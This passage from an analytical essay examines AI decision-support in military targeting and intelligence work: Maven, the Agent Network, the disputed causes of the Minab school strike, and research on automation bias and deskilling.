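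A more encouraging, unplanned result was that ChatGPT presented some trends as good that some managers had considered bad, which started a discussion. In the minister's office, a model might describe a long mobilisation as a strain on the neighbour when the staff had seen it only as a threat. The staff would benefit if they compared the reasons for each interpretation, but not if they just adopted the model's interpretation.

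### What American defence systems do

The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, has gone beyond workshops with its Agent Network, unveiled on 25 June 2026 according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The system does not select or strike targets on its own, and commanders remain in charge of every decision.

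The announcement promises rigorous testing and oversight but contains no test results. It also doesn't specify how many options a commander sees or whether the system keeps a record of those it rejects. Language models sometimes drop plausible hypotheses before they give a final answer, so a commander can make the final choice without ever learning that a better option existed.

Richards and Arrington add that in August 2026 the department made a version of ChatGPT available to its workforce for document-heavy planning and logistics work. An officer may therefore now get a first draft of an estimate or plan from a general-purpose chatbot as well as specialised military software.

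The best-documented specialised system is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. Image-recognition software marks possible targets. A user can select one and compare the aircraft or weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel. Maven also ranks these options, and the user can then order the strike.

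A former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, said that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, confirmed part of this for the 2026 war with Iran. In the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he describes Maven as generating courses of action for strike units, including the direction of attack and the munitions. These options cover how to carry out a strike, which is much narrower than considering alternatives to striking.

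CSIS collects several striking figures on Maven, most of which come from people involved in the programme:

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| About 20 people matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 | An assessment of US Army exercises in 2023–24 |
| Language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition | An unnamed official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency |
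| Before such tools, staff spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it | Drew Cukor, founding director of Project Maven |
| The number of users has doubled every six months for over two years | Palantir |

None of these figures measures whether commanders made better decisions. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour or judgment, but it doesn't support this with a comparison of errors.

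As with the DASH plans, staff could use the time they save to do more analysis. If Cukor's figures are right, a 100-hour job includes 97 hours of collecting and only 3 of analysis. If software cut the collecting to 10 hours, the same deadline would leave 90 hours for analysis.

In the Iran war, commanders seem to have used much of the extra speed to strike more targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. By July the head of US forces in the region reportedly considered the target list mostly exhausted, yet the war continued into November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that such systems do not address whether more strikes lead to strategic success.

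### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ. The case concerns targeting rather than scenario writing, but it shows how hard it is to learn from reports of a single failure.

Early accounts of the strike on a school in Iran blamed people rather than AI. The New York Times (2026) quoted officials who thought a common human error was a more likely cause than new technology. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) spoke to former military officials and others familiar with the campaign, who believed the site came from a target list the United States had built up over decades. Analysts had apparently missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite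 images, as well as public information about the school. Albergotti argues that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake.

Later reports added more causes. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The software for developing targets had built-in alerts about this. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019. Nobody saw the note, partly because the military's systems did not share information.

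*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, September 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review described a series of preventable failures, including over-reliance on AI.

These accounts may all be true, but they imply different remedies. If staff approved the target because they trusted the software that presented it, they showed automation bias. If they carried on after the software warned them that the intelligence was old, they ignored a correct warning. An office might respond to automation bias by making its staff rely less on the software, but that would not make them heed its warnings.

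The companies have said little to settle the matter. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June 2026, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision. Press accounts of Claude's general role also differ. The New York Times reports that it helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, while The Decoder reports that the Maven system, with Claude inside it, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

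The Pentagon's findings could resolve some of this. The investigators submitted them to US Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by the Californian station KEYT. An official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, covered Congress's demand for the findings in July, but O'Connor found them still unpublished on 26 November. Until they appear, outsiders depend on anonymous officials, some of whom may have reasons to blame the software or protect it.

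Even a full report on Minab would not show whether AI makes such mistakes more or less common. If one target in 1,000 is really a school or a hospital, with or without AI, a force that strikes 100 targets a day will make this mistake about once every ten days. A force that strikes 1,000 a day will make it about once a day, causing ten times the harm with the same standard of judgment.

The military cannot find out whether the error rate has changed unless it knows which strikes used AI. A US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" this for specific strikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that nobody can say whether the tools make things better or worse unless someone checks the results afterwards. The minister's office could avoid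 this problem by recording which scenarios a model wrote, what staff believed before reading them and what they then decided.

If the report about the 2019 note is right, someone had recorded signs that the site had changed, but the people who approved the strike did not see them. A model that relies on the same outdated file could write ten scenarios for the minister that all repeat the mistake.

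### Whether people think less when AI is available

Over-reliance could also develop slowly, as people stop doing the analysis that a model can do for them. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least weekly. The workers described 936 tasks they had used it for, and reported whether they had thought critically and how much effort that had taken.

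Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Workers also said they spent less mental effort on producing material and more on checking facts, fitting the AI's answer to their needs and supervising the work.

The result fits the fear that AI replaces people's own analysis, but other explanations are possible. People may trust AI most on routine tasks that need little thought, such as tidying up a memo, or people who dislike effort may be more willing to trust it. The survey had no comparison group without AI, relied on people's memories of their own thinking, and did not measure the quality of their work. Less effort is a benefit if the work is just as good and people use the time saved for something harder.

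For the minister's staff, the change in the kind of thinking they do may matter more than their total effort. An analyst may work hard at checking whether a model's five explanations fit the evidence and never look for a sixth. The World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* reports a similar worry, that practitioners may spend more time validating than imagining. Several of those surveyed also warned of a "deskilling effect". These are informed opinions, not measurements of lost skill.

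More reliable tools could make users worse at catching errors. A review of earlier research, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people followed more wrong advice from automation that was consistently accurate than from automation whose accuracy varied. They can still do better overall with the accurate tool. For example, if a model is wrong 20% of the time and its users catch half the errors, 10% of its answers mislead them. If a better model is wrong 5% of the time and they catch only a fifth of the errors, 4% of its answers mislead them, although each error is more likely to reach the minister.

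### Whether unaided skill declines

A study of doctors provides more direct evidence, because it measured what they found when they worked without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but used it for only some patients. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

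| | Patients | Share in whom the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, examined without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, examined with it | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts become less attentive or less motivated without them.

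However, the total number of examinations in the table rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record. Detection with AI was lower than unaided detection had been before, which suggests that something besides the doctors' unaided work changed, although weaker skills could also have lowered the results with AI.

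The researchers did not choose at random which centres received AI, and they had no centres without AI for comparison over the same months. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have formed a habit of waiting for the screen to alert them, and perhaps could break it quickly. A stronger study would introduce AI at randomly chosen centres, test all the doctors without it, and test them again after several months of unaided work.

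The result may not carry over to intelligence analysis. Doctors search images for the same kinds of growth many times a week, while analysts have to think of explanations for events that seldom recur. Analysts could lose the habit of listing their own explanations before reading someone else's, but they might also learn new possibilities from a model and remember them when working alone.

Neither the workers' survey nor the colonoscopy study tested intelligence analysts or policy officials. The trials described earlier did test officers and officials, but none took AI away after months of regular use to test their unaided judgment. The Colorado examiners wrote good questionnaires in the weeks without AI, but they used it only in alternate weeks and so stayed in practice.

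An intelligence office could run a similar test with closed cases. It would randomly assign some analysts to use a model for six months and others to work without one. Both groups would then list explanations for the same new cases unaided, and the office would count how often each group's lists included the true explanation. It would also need to test both groups at the start and give them enough time to write proper lists.

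### Smaller staffs and fewer independent views

Organisations can also lose independent analysis by employing fewer people to do it. Richards and Arrington argue that AI should shrink the part of a military headquarters that produces information but leave the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it largely intact. They want the Pentagon to test this at one headquarters. A smaller staff is easier to disperse and harder for an enemy to detect, but they warn that it may cope badly if it loses its network or a senior officer during a crisis.

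A smaller staff would also leave the minister with fewer people who might notice a missing explanation. Junior analysts often learn the work by collecting facts and writing first drafts. If a model takes over those tasks, the office may later have fewer senior analysts who can judge the model's output. This risk is plausible but unmeasured, and an office could reduce it by giving junior staff more time to challenge finished analyses.

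The cost of lost practice depends partly on how often people must work without AI. Suppose analysts with no history of using AI find the right explanation in 48% of cases. With a model they find it in 54%, but regular use lowers their unaided accuracy to 42%. If the model is unavailable in one case in ten, their average is

0.9 × 54% + 0.1 × 42% = 52.8%

which is still better than 48%. The office gains on average as long as the model is available more than half the time. But the cases are not equally important. An adversary that plans an attack may begin by cutting the networks the model runs on, and the analysts would then have to do without it in the crisis where a mistake costs most.
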